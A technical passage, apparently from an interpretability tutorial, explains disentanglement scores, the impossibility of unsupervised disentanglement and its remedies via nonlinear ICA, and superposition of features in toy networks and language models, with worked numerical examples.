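PCA selects directions by variance. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, instead trained directions to have distinguishable effects. They kept the generator fixed and learned a matrix A with one direction per column. At each step they drew a random code, a direction k and a step size ε between −6 and 6, and generated one image from the original code and one from the shifted code. A second network, the reconstructor, took both images as input and predicted k and ε. Training adjusted A and the reconstructor together to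 reduce the error in both predictions.

When they didn't limit the directions' lengths, the lengths grew until shifting along a direction turned almost every image into the same picture. This made the direction easy to recognise but useless. They therefore fixed each direction's length at 1 and, on some datasets, also required the directions to be orthogonal.

They measured how accurately the reconstructor identified the directions. They also had eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision judge the directions by viewing sweeps from ten random codes. An assessor counted a direction as interpretable if it worked consistently across the codes and changed a single, easily understood factor. Each cell below gives the accuracy, then the average share of directions that assessors called interpretable.

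| Directions | Handwritten digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.46 / 0.06 | 0.85 / 0.00 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.19 |
| Coordinate axes | 0.48 / 0.00 | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.22 | 0.66 / 0.66 |
| Learned | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.99 / 0.26 | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.69 |

The reconstructor's accuracy and the assessors' judgments can differ widely. On anime faces, the reconstructor recognised random directions 85% of the time, although the assessors found none of them interpretable. On BigGAN, raising the number of learned directions from 15 to 120 lowered the accuracy from 0.99 to 0.85 but raised the interpretable share from 0.30 to 0.69. Training also optimised accuracy, so this measure favours the learned directions. The assessors' judgments are better evidence, and they show a large advantage for digits and almost none for celebrity faces or for BigGAN's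 own coordinate axes. However, the assessors judged each direction separately, so duplicates could all count as interpretable. Voynov and Babenko report that learning many directions often produced duplicates.

### Scores that use known factors

All the standard disentanglement scores compare codes with the true factors, so they need labels. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores also need groups of images that share the value of one factor.

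The **BetaVAE score** is the linear classifier's accuracy in predicting the shared factor in Higgins and colleagues' dSprites test. For each coordinate, the classifier receives the absolute difference between paired codes, averaged over a batch of pairs. A coordinate that tracks the shared factor should have a small average difference.

Kim and Mnih explain why their beta-VAE that ignored rotation still scored 100%. When the images shared a position or a size, the difference for that factor was near zero. When they shared a rotation, none of the differences for position and size was near zero, so the classifier could identify rotation from that. A linear classifier can also combine several coordinates, so a high score doesn't require one coordinate per factor.

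**FactorVAE score.** Kim and Mnih designed this score to avoid both problems. The procedure fixes one factor, encodes a batch of images in which the others vary, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the whole dataset. The coordinate with the smallest remaining variance is then paired with the fixed factor. After many batches, each coordinate is assigned to the factor it was paired with most often, and the score is the share of pairings that match this assignment. If the code omits a factor, no coordinate consistently has the smallest variance when that factor is fixed, so the score falls.

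*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* describes each of the other main scores as a single number computed from a table that relates every latent to every factor.

**Mutual information gap (MIG).** For each factor vₖ, find the two latents that have the highest mutual information with it, and compute

MIGₖ = [I(z_best; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ),

where H(vₖ) is the factor's entropy. The score is the average over factors. Chen and colleagues use a gap, rather than the highest value alone, to penalise rotated codes, in which several latents each carry part of a factor, and redundant codes, in which a second latent repeats what the first already carries.

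**Separated attribute predictability (SAP)** is also an average gap between the best and second-best latent, but it scores each latent by how well it alone predicts the factor. For a continuous factor, the score is the R² of a linear regression. Implementations differ for categorical factors. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) uses the balanced accuracy of a decision tree, whereas *A Sober Look* uses the error of a linear classifier. SAP values from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

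**Modularity.** This score, introduced by Ridgeway and Mozer, starts from each latent instead of each factor. If mᵢₖ is the mutual information between latent i and factor k, θᵢ is the largest of these values for latent i, and there are K factors, the latent's modularity is

1 − Σ mᵢₖ² / (θᵢ² (K − 1)),

where the sum leaves out the latent's best factor. With two factors, a latent that has 1 bit of information about one and 0.5 bits about the other gets 0.75. The overall score is the average over latents.

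**Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI).** Eastwood and Williams proposed training a model, called a probe, to predict each factor from all the latents. The probe gives a matrix R, in which Rᵢⱼ is the importance of latent i for predicting factor j, and each factor's importances add up to 1. Three scores follow:

- Disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of a latent's importance across the factors. It is 1 if the latent helps predict only one factor and 0 if it helps predict all of them equally. The average gives more weight to latents with more total importance.
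- Completeness is 1 minus the entropy of a factor's importance across the latents. It is 1 if a single latent predicts the factor and 0 if all of them contribute equally.
- Informativeness is 1 minus the probe's prediction error.

The entropies use logarithms whose base is the number of factors or latents, so they range from 0 to 1. DCI disentanglement matches the criterion that each latent responds to only one factor, and completeness adds the requirement that only one latent captures each factor.

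Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) added two scores, explicitness and size, in *DCI-ES*. Explicitness measures how easily a probe can use the information in a code. To compute it, they train probes of increasing capacity and plot prediction error against capacity. The score is 1 if the smallest probe reaches the lowest error, and 0 if the error falls in a straight line from a simple baseline's error to the best possible value. Size is the number of factors divided by the number of latents.

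One test of these scores used about a million photographs of a robotic arm, labelled with seven factors. In one comparison code, each dimension was a linear combination of the true factor values with nearly equal weights.

| Code | Probe | D | C | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly mixed factors | Neural network | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VAE | Neural network | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
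| Beta-VAE | Neural network | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Raw pixels | Neural network | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Beta-VAE | Random forest | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Raw pixels | Random forest | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

A linear probe can undo linear mixing exactly, so the mixed factors are fully informative and explicit despite their low disentanglement. The beta-VAE had about three times the VAE's disentanglement but nearly the same explicitness. Scores depended heavily on the probe. Raw pixels scored 0.84 for disentanglement with a random forest, well above the beta-VAE, but 0.22 with a neural network.

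Eastwood and colleagues also connect the scores to identifiability. If a code has as many latents as there are factors, the probe is linear, and disentanglement, completeness and informativeness all equal 1, the code recovers the factors up to order and sign. If only informativeness and explicitness equal 1, and the smallest probe is linear, the code may still differ from the factors by any invertible linear transformation, including a rotation.

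In another experiment, explicitness correlated strongly with performance on 14 artificial tasks (0.96 with linear probes), while disentanglement and completeness correlated much less. But the tasks were to predict linear combinations of the factors or whether a factor exceeded its median, which favours any code from which a linear probe can recover the factors. The results are therefore weak evidence about which score matters for interpretation.

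Researchers who study identifiability often use the **mean correlation coefficient (MCC)**. It takes the absolute correlation between every latent and every factor, pairs each factor with a different latent to maximize the total correlation, and averages over the pairs. If there are more latents than factors, the unpaired latents don't affect the score. The same calculation can compare the latents of two trained models without labels, but it then measures how consistent the models are with each other rather than how well they recover the true factors.

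A disentanglement score can only reflect the labelled factors. A latent that mixes size with an unlabelled property, such as outline thickness, will appear to respond to size alone.

### When two latents share one factor

Suppose a code has three latents and the data have two independent factors. Latents 1 and 2 share factor A equally, and latent 3 carries factor B. The importance matrix is

| | Factor A | Factor B |
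|---|---|---|
| **Latent 1** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Latent 2** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Latent 3** | 0 | 1 |

Each latent matters for only one factor, so DCI disentanglement is 1. The importances of the three latents for A are ½, ½ and 0. Their base-3 entropy is log₃2 ≈ 0.63, so the completeness score for A is 1 − log₃2 ≈ 0.37. The completeness score for B is 1, so the average is 0.68. The MIG for A is 0 because latents 1 and 2 have the same mutual information with it. If latent 3 determines B exactly, the MIG for B is 1 and the average MIG is 0.5.

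Two latents can share a factor equally in different ways:

- *Copies*: both latents equal A.
- *Sum*: A is proportional to the sum of two independent Gaussian latents.
- *Cases*: A is a property that is present half the time, latent 1 is active in half of those cases and latent 2 in the other half. B is also present half the time.

The last column of the next table shows the opposite arrangement. A and B are both present half the time. Latent 1 is 2A + B, so its value determines both A and B. The other latents are idle, and the modularity average excludes them.

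| Score | Copies | Sum | Cases | One latent for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Modularity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Completeness for A | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |
| MIG for A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FactorVAE score | 1 | about 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| MCC | 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

Disentanglement and modularity penalise only the mixing of factors in one latent, while completeness and MIG penalise only the splitting of a factor across latents. *FAVAE* (2019), which applies a VAE to sequences, notes that on simple data a large beta could gather every factor in one latent and still give a high MIG, so its experiments excluded such models. Locatello and colleagues found that most of these scores correlate at least mildly across trained VAEs, but correlated scores can still disagree on a particular code.

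The FactorVAE score falls in the "cases" arrangement because, when A is present, latents 1 and 2 are more evenly split between on and off than in the whole dataset. This raises their scaled variance to 1.33, while that of latent 3 stays at 1. The metric picks the latent with the lowest scaled variance, so it picks latent 3 even though the fixed factor is A.

Completeness also depends on the probe. The table assumes that the probe splits its weight equally between the two copies, but a probe penalised for using many latents could put all its weight on one copy. Completeness for A would then rise from 0.37 to 1, although the code hasn't changed.

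A sensible representation can have low completeness or MIG. The angles of a full turn form a circle, and a single coordinate can't represent a circle without a jump somewhere, so a smooth code for rotation needs at least two coordinates. The beta-VAE's sine and cosine coordinates are a sensible solution, but splitting rotation across two coordinates lowers both scores.

Sparse autoencoders often split a factor across several latents, because their dictionaries are large and nobody knows how many factors there should be. Completeness and MIG disagree more about such splits as the dictionary grows. If two latents out of 16,384 share a factor equally, its completeness is 1 − 1/14, or about 0.93 out of a maximum of 1, because the entropy uses logarithms to base 16,384. Its MIG is still 0, the lowest possible score.

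## Can unlabelled data determine the right coordinates?

A beta-VAE sometimes recovers the factors of variation from unlabelled images, but no method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Locatello and colleagues proved it for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Let z be the list of factor values. Their theorem states that infinitely many invertible functions f map the set of possible values of z onto itself and meet two conditions:

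- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- At almost every point, a small change in any one coordinate of z changes every coordinate of f(z).

As in the earlier rotation of position and size, a second model can use f(z) as its latents and reverse f in its decoder, so we can't tell from the images which set of latents is the true one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) points out that this holds even with infinite data, which would be enough for a supervised method as simple as nearest neighbours to converge on the right answer.

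For two standard Gaussian factors, f can be a rotation by any angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees. If the first decoder is a matrix D and the rotation is R, the second decoder is DRᵀ. The first model's data have covariance DDᵀ and the second's have DRᵀRDᵀ, which is the same because RᵀR is the identity matrix. A zero-mean Gaussian is fully determined by its covariance, so the two models produce the same data distribution.

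The same problem arises with other distributions. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, their values fill a square, and rotating the square directly would change the region it covers. Locatello and colleagues instead convert each factor to the standard Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotate the result, and convert back, which keeps the values within the original square. The table shows this procedure for three points, using a 45-degree rotation with coordinates (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

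| Original factors | As Gaussian values | After rotation | Converted back |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (1.81, 0) | (0.97, 0.50) |

Each row changes one factor from the row above, and both final coordinates change every time. Over the whole square, the final coordinates are again independent and uniform. The same steps work for any independent factors with a density, since replacing each value with its percentile makes every factor uniform.

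The theorem doesn't cover factors that depend on one another, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for them. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that a model of this kind is unidentifiable under any prior that is the same for every data point.

### The same problem in nonlinear ICA

Statisticians had known about this difficulty for twenty years from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent sources from their mixtures. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) describes the classical version, which assumes that the mixing is linear and loses no information. If at most one source is Gaussian, independence then determines the sources up to order and scale. For example, two uniform sources fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation stands the square on one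 corner. A large value of one coordinate then means the other must be near the middle, so the rotated coordinates are not independent and ICA can rule them out.

If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to determine the right coordinates. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) summarises the result by saying that there are infinitely many solutions with independent components. The Darmois construction gives one such solution for any pair of measurements x₁ and x₂. Let s₁ be the percentile of x₁, and let s₂ be the percentile of x₂ among cases with the same x₁. Then s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniform however the measurements arose. But s₁ depends only on x₁, so it mixes all the factors that affect x₁.

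Locatello and colleagues acknowledge this precedent. They describe their own contribution as an explicit way to build two sets of latents that are completely entangled with each other.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible decoder, but a method can still succeed on a particular dataset. Training may favour some coordinates over others, as it does with the beta-VAE's diagonal posterior. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success depends on both the method and the data, because the method has to favour one set of coordinates and that set has to match the true factors. Zietlow and colleagues altered the images so that the favoured coordinates no longer matched the true factors, and left the method unchanged.

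### Results from 12,000 models

To see how well existing methods work in practice, Locatello and colleagues tested the beta-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. They trained each at six regularisation strengths (values of β, for the beta-VAE) with 50 random seeds on seven image datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had ten latent coordinates and the same architecture, optimiser and number of training steps. The datasets were dSprites, three variants of it (with coloured shapes, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* as backgrounds), Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D.

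They measured the models with six disentanglement scores and used regression to estimate how much of the variation in the scores each choice explained. The objective alone explained 37% on average. The objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and they attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. The next table shows their figures averaged over the six scores.

| Dataset | Objective alone | Objective and strength | Left to the seed |
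|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 56% | 44% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 64% | 36% |
| dSprites | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 77% | 23% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 83% | 17% |

The objective explains less of the variation than hyperparameters and seeds combined, but the strength adds only 22 percentage points to the objective's 37. On SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites, the objective explains most of the variation by itself. The split also depends on the six strengths tested, and a wider range would probably have raised strength's share. The seed's large share is harder to dismiss. Repeating the same training run with a different seed can give a much better or worse result, and on Cars3D, a lucky run at a bad setting often beat an unlucky run at a good one.

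No objective was consistently best across the datasets and scores. The methods did generally achieve what their losses reward. As Locatello and colleagues increased regularisation, total correlation fell in codes sampled from the encoder, which include its noise. But the total correlation of the encoder's means, which usually serve as the representation, generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, whose covariance penalty applies to the means. A plausible reason that the samples and means differ is that noise hides correlations in the samples. A nearly collapsed coordinate can have tiny means that closely follow another coordinate's, while its samples look like independent noise.

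### Choosing a good run without labels

A method that works only on some runs is still useful if people can tell which runs worked. Locatello and colleagues checked whether successful runs could be identified without labels, using quantities such as the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE loss and the total correlation. Some of these correlated with the disentanglement scores on some datasets, but the researchers found no consistent pattern.

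They also tested whether good settings carry over from a labelled dataset. They picked the objective and strength that scored best on one dataset with one seed, then trained with a new seed and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the selected setting did at least as well.

| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
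| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Random choice would give about 50%. The selected settings did well when the dataset and the score stayed the same, but in that case the researcher already has labels for the data of interest. When both changed, selection helped very little. Settings transferred well between dSprites and its coloured variant, but these are nearly the same dataset.

The drop from 80.7% to 62.6% on the same dataset shows that the best settings depend partly on which score is used. All the scores except modularity correlated with one another, strongly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions and mildly on the other datasets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores matched each other closely, as did the mutual information gap (MIG) and DCI disentanglement. The match between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising, because MIG penalises splitting and DCI disentanglement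 penalises mixing. The two faults probably often occur together in these VAEs, as they do in a rotated code. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, covers over 14,000 models, eight datasets and seven scores, and reaches the same main conclusions. It also reports that the scores differ systematically because of how they define disentanglement and how they estimate the relation between factors and latents.

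Researchers had hoped that a disentangled code would let a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each code and divided their accuracy with 100 training examples by their accuracy with 10,000. A code that makes learning easier should have a higher ratio. More disentangled models did not reliably have higher ratios, although MIG and DCI disentanglement were associated with higher ratios on Shapes3D when the classifier was a set of decision trees. The ratio is also an imperfect measure, since some AnnealedVAE models had high ratios only because their codes were so poor that the classifiers did badly with any number of examples.

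On several datasets, higher scores did correlate with higher accuracy, but this may be because some scores partly measure how much information the code contains. Locatello and colleagues add that few of their models were reliably disentangled, so better models might give a different result. They also studied only images, mostly synthetic ones with a few independent factors. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on these VAEs without labels, but weaker evidence about whether disentanglement is useful in general.

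A few labels can solve much of the selection problem. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (Locatello, 2021) reports later experiments on seven datasets, in which labels for roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of the images were enough to train disentangled models and to identify them, even when the labels were imprecise. For a dataset the size of dSprites, 0.01% is about 74 images. Someone must already know the factors to label them, so this method can check for known factors but won't discover new ones. The other remedies add information or assumptions that don't name the factors.

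### Auxiliary variables

Khemakhem and colleagues add a second observed variable, u, for every data point. It might be a class label, the time a picture was taken, or the previous frame of a video, and it doesn't have to be the value of any factor. They let the prior over the latents change with u and call the resulting model an identifiable VAE, or iVAE.

To see why this helps, suppose images come in two groups and u records the group. In group A, both latents are standard Gaussians. Group B differs in one of three ways. The last column gives the covariance in group B after rotating the latents by 45 degrees.

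| What differs in group B | Variances of z₁ and z₂ in B | Covariance after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| The variance of z₁ only | 4 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Both variances, equally | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| Only the means | 1 and 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the rotated latents are independent in group A but correlated in group B, so requiring independence within every group rules out the rotation. In the other two rows, the rotated latents are independent in both groups, so knowing the group doesn't determine the axes. To determine them, the auxiliary variable has to affect the latents differently from each other, and the difference has to involve more than their averages.

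The theorem extends this reasoning from rotations to nonlinear changes of coordinates. It requires four main assumptions:

- The latents are independent of one another once u is known.
- Given u, each latent's distribution belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian.
- The distributions change with u.
- The decoder never maps two different codes to the same output, and any noise is added afterwards.

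Khemakhem and colleagues show that the model then recovers the true latents up to a separate transformation of each one, followed by an invertible linear map. This map can still mix the latents, but it reduces to a reordering if, roughly speaking, u changes more than just the means, as in the first row of the table. Each coordinate then represents a single factor, though possibly stretched or squashed. On synthetic data with known latents, an iVAE closely approximated the true joint distribution of latents and data, while an ordinary VAE did not.

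According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee requires an infinitely flexible model, infinite data, an encoder that can represent the exact posterior, and training that finds the global optimum. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) points out that assuming the latents are independent given u is also restrictive, because the prior can't represent dependencies between them. For example, if u is the year a photograph was taken, and height and weight are correlated among people photographed in the same year, the theorem doesn't apply.

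### Pairs that share some factors

Two video frames taken a moment apart usually differ in a few ways and match in the rest. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) use such pairs instead of single images in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. Their model draws a set of factors and decodes it into the first image, then redraws k of the factors and decodes the result into the second. The algorithm receives both images but no label showing which factors changed.

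With position and size as the factors and k = 1, each pair differs in either position or size. Only one latent changes between the two images in the correct coordinates, but both change in the rotated coordinates u and v, because each of these mixes position and size. A model that uses u and v therefore can't fit the pairs under the assumption that a single latent changes at a time, so the pairs give a reason to reject u and v that single images don't.

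The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The factors are independent and continuous.
- The decoder is smooth and invertible, with a smooth inverse.
- The number k is known and is the same for every pair.
- For every factor, there is some chance that two randomly chosen pairs have that factor, and no other, in common among the factors they hold fixed.

If size and colour always changed together or stayed fixed together, the last condition would fail, and a model couldn't separate them using the pairs. When all the conditions hold and data are unlimited, any model of this form that matches the distribution of pairs recovers each factor in its own coordinate, up to the order of the coordinates and a separate transformation of each. Earlier methods usually needed annotations of what the two images shared. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses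 when such information is sufficient. It covers labels for only some factors, pairs that match on a known factor, and pairs ranked by a factor.

In practice k is unknown, so Locatello, Poole and colleagues estimate it for each pair. They adapt the beta-VAE as follows:

1. Encode both images and compute, for each coordinate, the KL divergence between the two encoder distributions.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest of these values.
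3. Treat every coordinate below the threshold as shared, and replace its two distributions with an average.
4. Decode both images and apply the usual beta-VAE loss to each.

For example, if four coordinates have divergences of 0.1, 0.2, 4.0 and 0.1, the threshold is 2.05, and only the third coordinate counts as changed. Averaging gives each of the other three a single value for the pair, so the model has to represent all the differences between the images in the third coordinate.

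The threshold rule is guaranteed to find the right k only if the encoder is already disentangled, which is circular, but it seems to work anyway. Locatello, Poole and colleagues trained over 15,000 models on five datasets, including one of real photographs of a robotic arm, and report that the adaptive methods reliably learned disentangled codes without labels for choosing a model. They also found the codes useful for abstract reasoning, fairness and predictions under a changed data distribution. Learning from pairs is the most practical of the remedies described here, because pairs are often easy to collect. It still requires some factors to stay fixed within each pair, and in natural video the camera, lighting and objects may all change slightly at once.

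Text has no frames, but researchers can construct pairs of sentences that differ in a few concepts. Sparse shift autoencoders apply a related idea to the differences between a language model's representations of two texts.

### Restrictions on the decoder

The third remedy uses single unlabelled examples and restricts how the factors can affect the data. The strictest version requires the decoder to be a local isometry, meaning that a small step of a given length in the latent space always moves the output by the same distance. The warped square from the start of this section doesn't preserve step lengths. The steps from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.5) and from there to (0.9, 0.9) are both 0.4 long, but in the warped coordinates they are about 0.45 and 0.35 long. So if a decoder that uses the original coordinates is a local isometry, the equivalent decoder that uses the warped coordinates can't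 be.

Two locally isometric decoders for the same data can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift of their latents. This reduces the problem to linear ICA, where the independence of the factors determines the rotation if at most one factor is Gaussian. Horan and colleagues proved identifiability for local isometries in 2021. Local isometry is a strong assumption, because in dSprites a step in position changes far more pixels than a step in rotation. Rescaling each coordinate can correct for this on average but not for every image.

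Weaker versions allow the lengths to vary. They are easiest to compare by the columns of the decoder's Jacobian.

| Condition | Angle between columns | Lengths of columns |
|---|---|---|
| Local isometry | 90 degrees | All 1 |
| Conformal map | 90 degrees | Equal at each point, but different from point to point |
| Independent mechanism analysis | 90 degrees | Any |

Gresele and colleagues introduced independent mechanism analysis in 2021 and showed that orthogonal columns rule out some of the false solutions of nonlinear ICA. Later work proved identifiability for conformal maps. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) extends these results to decoders with orthogonal columns of any length, in two propositions. The first requires the factors to be independent, with at most one Gaussian. The second allows the factors to depend on one another,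 but they must have a bounded range and every combination of their values must be possible. In both cases, the model recovers the factors up to order and a separate transformation of each.

Both propositions also need a technical condition that excludes some interactions between latents. As Simon and colleagues describe it, varying factors together must reveal nothing that varying them one at a time would not. The condition compares the candidate decoders with one another, so it would be hard to check on a real dataset.

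They illustrate the second proposition with the position of a ball on a rectangular field. The position can be described by horizontal and vertical distance, or by angle and distance from a fixed point. In each pair, the two coordinates have orthogonal effects on the ball's position. On a rectangle, every combination of horizontal and vertical distance occurs, but not every combination of distance and angle, so the rule selects the first pair. On a field shaped like a quarter of a ring, the same rule would select distance and angle. The coordinates the method recovers therefore depend on which examples the dataset contains, and may differ from the ones people find natural.

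Simon and colleagues tested the theory with normalising flows, invertible networks that can compute the probability of each data point exactly. They generated data from 3, 6 or 9 factors, some independent and some dependent, using decoders with orthogonal columns. They trained 720 models, half with a penalty that encourages orthogonal columns. All the models fitted the data about equally well, but those without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors. The models with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

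This is good evidence that a model can fit the data without finding the factors, and that orthogonality, when it holds, can let the model find them. The experiment guaranteed orthogonality in advance, so it is not evidence that natural data satisfy this condition. Simon and colleagues also replaced the diagonal posterior of a beta-VAE with a more flexible one. DCI disentanglement fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, which agrees with Rolínek and colleagues' earlier result.

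The two theorems are compatible, although Simon and colleagues describe these findings as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. Locatello and colleagues allow the second model to have any decoder, whereas Simon and colleagues exclude the decoders that would create the ambiguity. Other recent work looks for further conditions that would remove the ambiguity. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) takes a geometric approach to nonlinear mixtures, *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) proposes another principle for identifiable representations, and *Beyond ICA* (2026) approaches identifiability through symmetry breaking.

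The results on auxiliary variables, pairs and decoders assume that the data has at least as many dimensions as there are factors, and that the decoder never gives two codes the same output. Both assumptions fail for language models under superposition, where features outnumber dimensions and some different combinations of feature strengths must therefore produce the same activation. Even someone who knew every feature direction couldn't always work out the strengths from an activation without another assumption, such as that only a few features are active at once.

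## Why do language model features not line up with coordinates?

Features may not line up with coordinates because their directions are rotated relative to the axes, as in the earlier table, where "past tense" and "question" each lay at 45 degrees to the neurons. Those two directions were perpendicular, so a rotation gave each its own coordinate. A layer may also hold more features than it has coordinates, and then no rotation can give every feature its own coordinate. The usual explanation of how a layer could hold that many features combines two hypotheses, either of which could be true without the other.

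The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space, so an activation is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are almost perpendicular. A layer with 100 dimensions that stores 60 features along perpendicular directions fits the linear representation hypothesis without superposition. Elhage and colleagues expect linear representations to be widespread, but only some of them to be free of superposition. Later work often merges the two hypotheses. For instance, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) includes having far more directions than dimensions in its definition of the linear representation hypothesis.

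Directions can also overlap without superposition. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). Measuring an activation along (1, 0) gives 1 for "cat" but also 0.6 for "happy". The weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the direction that a feature adds to the activation its representation vector, and the weights used to measure the feature its probe vector. Each probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features, but the representation vectors may overlap with one another. When there are more features than dimensions, the probe vectors can't all give 1 for their own feature and exactly 0 for every other feature.

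### Training a network to store too many features

To find out whether training produces superposition, Elhage and colleagues built a small network that has to squeeze n features into m dimensions and recover them:

1. Each feature xᵢ is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.
2. The network computes h = Wx, which has only m coordinates. Column i of W is the direction of feature i.
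3. It then computes x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with 0.
4. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors in feature i matter.

In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. Without the ReLU, it always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. With the ReLU, it did the same when all the features were always active. As the features became active less often, it began to store extra ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, starting with the least important.

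A hand calculation for two equally important features in one dimension shows why rarity matters. The network can store one feature and always guess the average for the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, at +1 and −1. Opposite directions cause no error when only one feature is active, because the ReLU sets the other feature's negative output to zero. When both are active, they partly cancel. If each is active with probability p, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4 for dropping a feature and p²/3 for using opposite directions, so opposite directions give a lower loss when p is small.

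| Probability p | Drop one feature | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Using opposite directions is better when p is below 4/7. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold drops to 0.16, because storing it also causes errors in the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues found similarly abrupt switches between strategies when they trained networks of this size. Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the paper, solved the two-feature case exactly and found that a network may also give both features the same direction when they are common and important.

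In larger networks, the features formed regular shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they often formed small groups, each in its own subspace perpendicular to those of the other groups.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
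| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues call some of this structure "too elegant to be true" and suspect that it is partly specific to the toy model. The amount of superposition also depends on how the network is trained. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that weight decay, which penalises large weights, changed how many features toy networks stored.

### Three features in two dimensions

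The triangle is small enough to work through completely. Let features A, B and C have directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, 0.87) and C = (−½, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. The next table shows the reading along each direction when each active feature has strength 1.

| Active features | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
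| A | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one of the three features is active, it is recovered exactly. If two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three are active, the activation is the same as when none is. This interference is tolerable only if the features rarely occur together. When each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one, compared with 57% when each is active on half of inputs.

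Rotating the axes doesn't help, since it leaves the angles between the features unchanged. If one axis points along A, then B and C both have coordinate −½ on that axis, and their coordinates on the other axis are 0.87 and −0.87.

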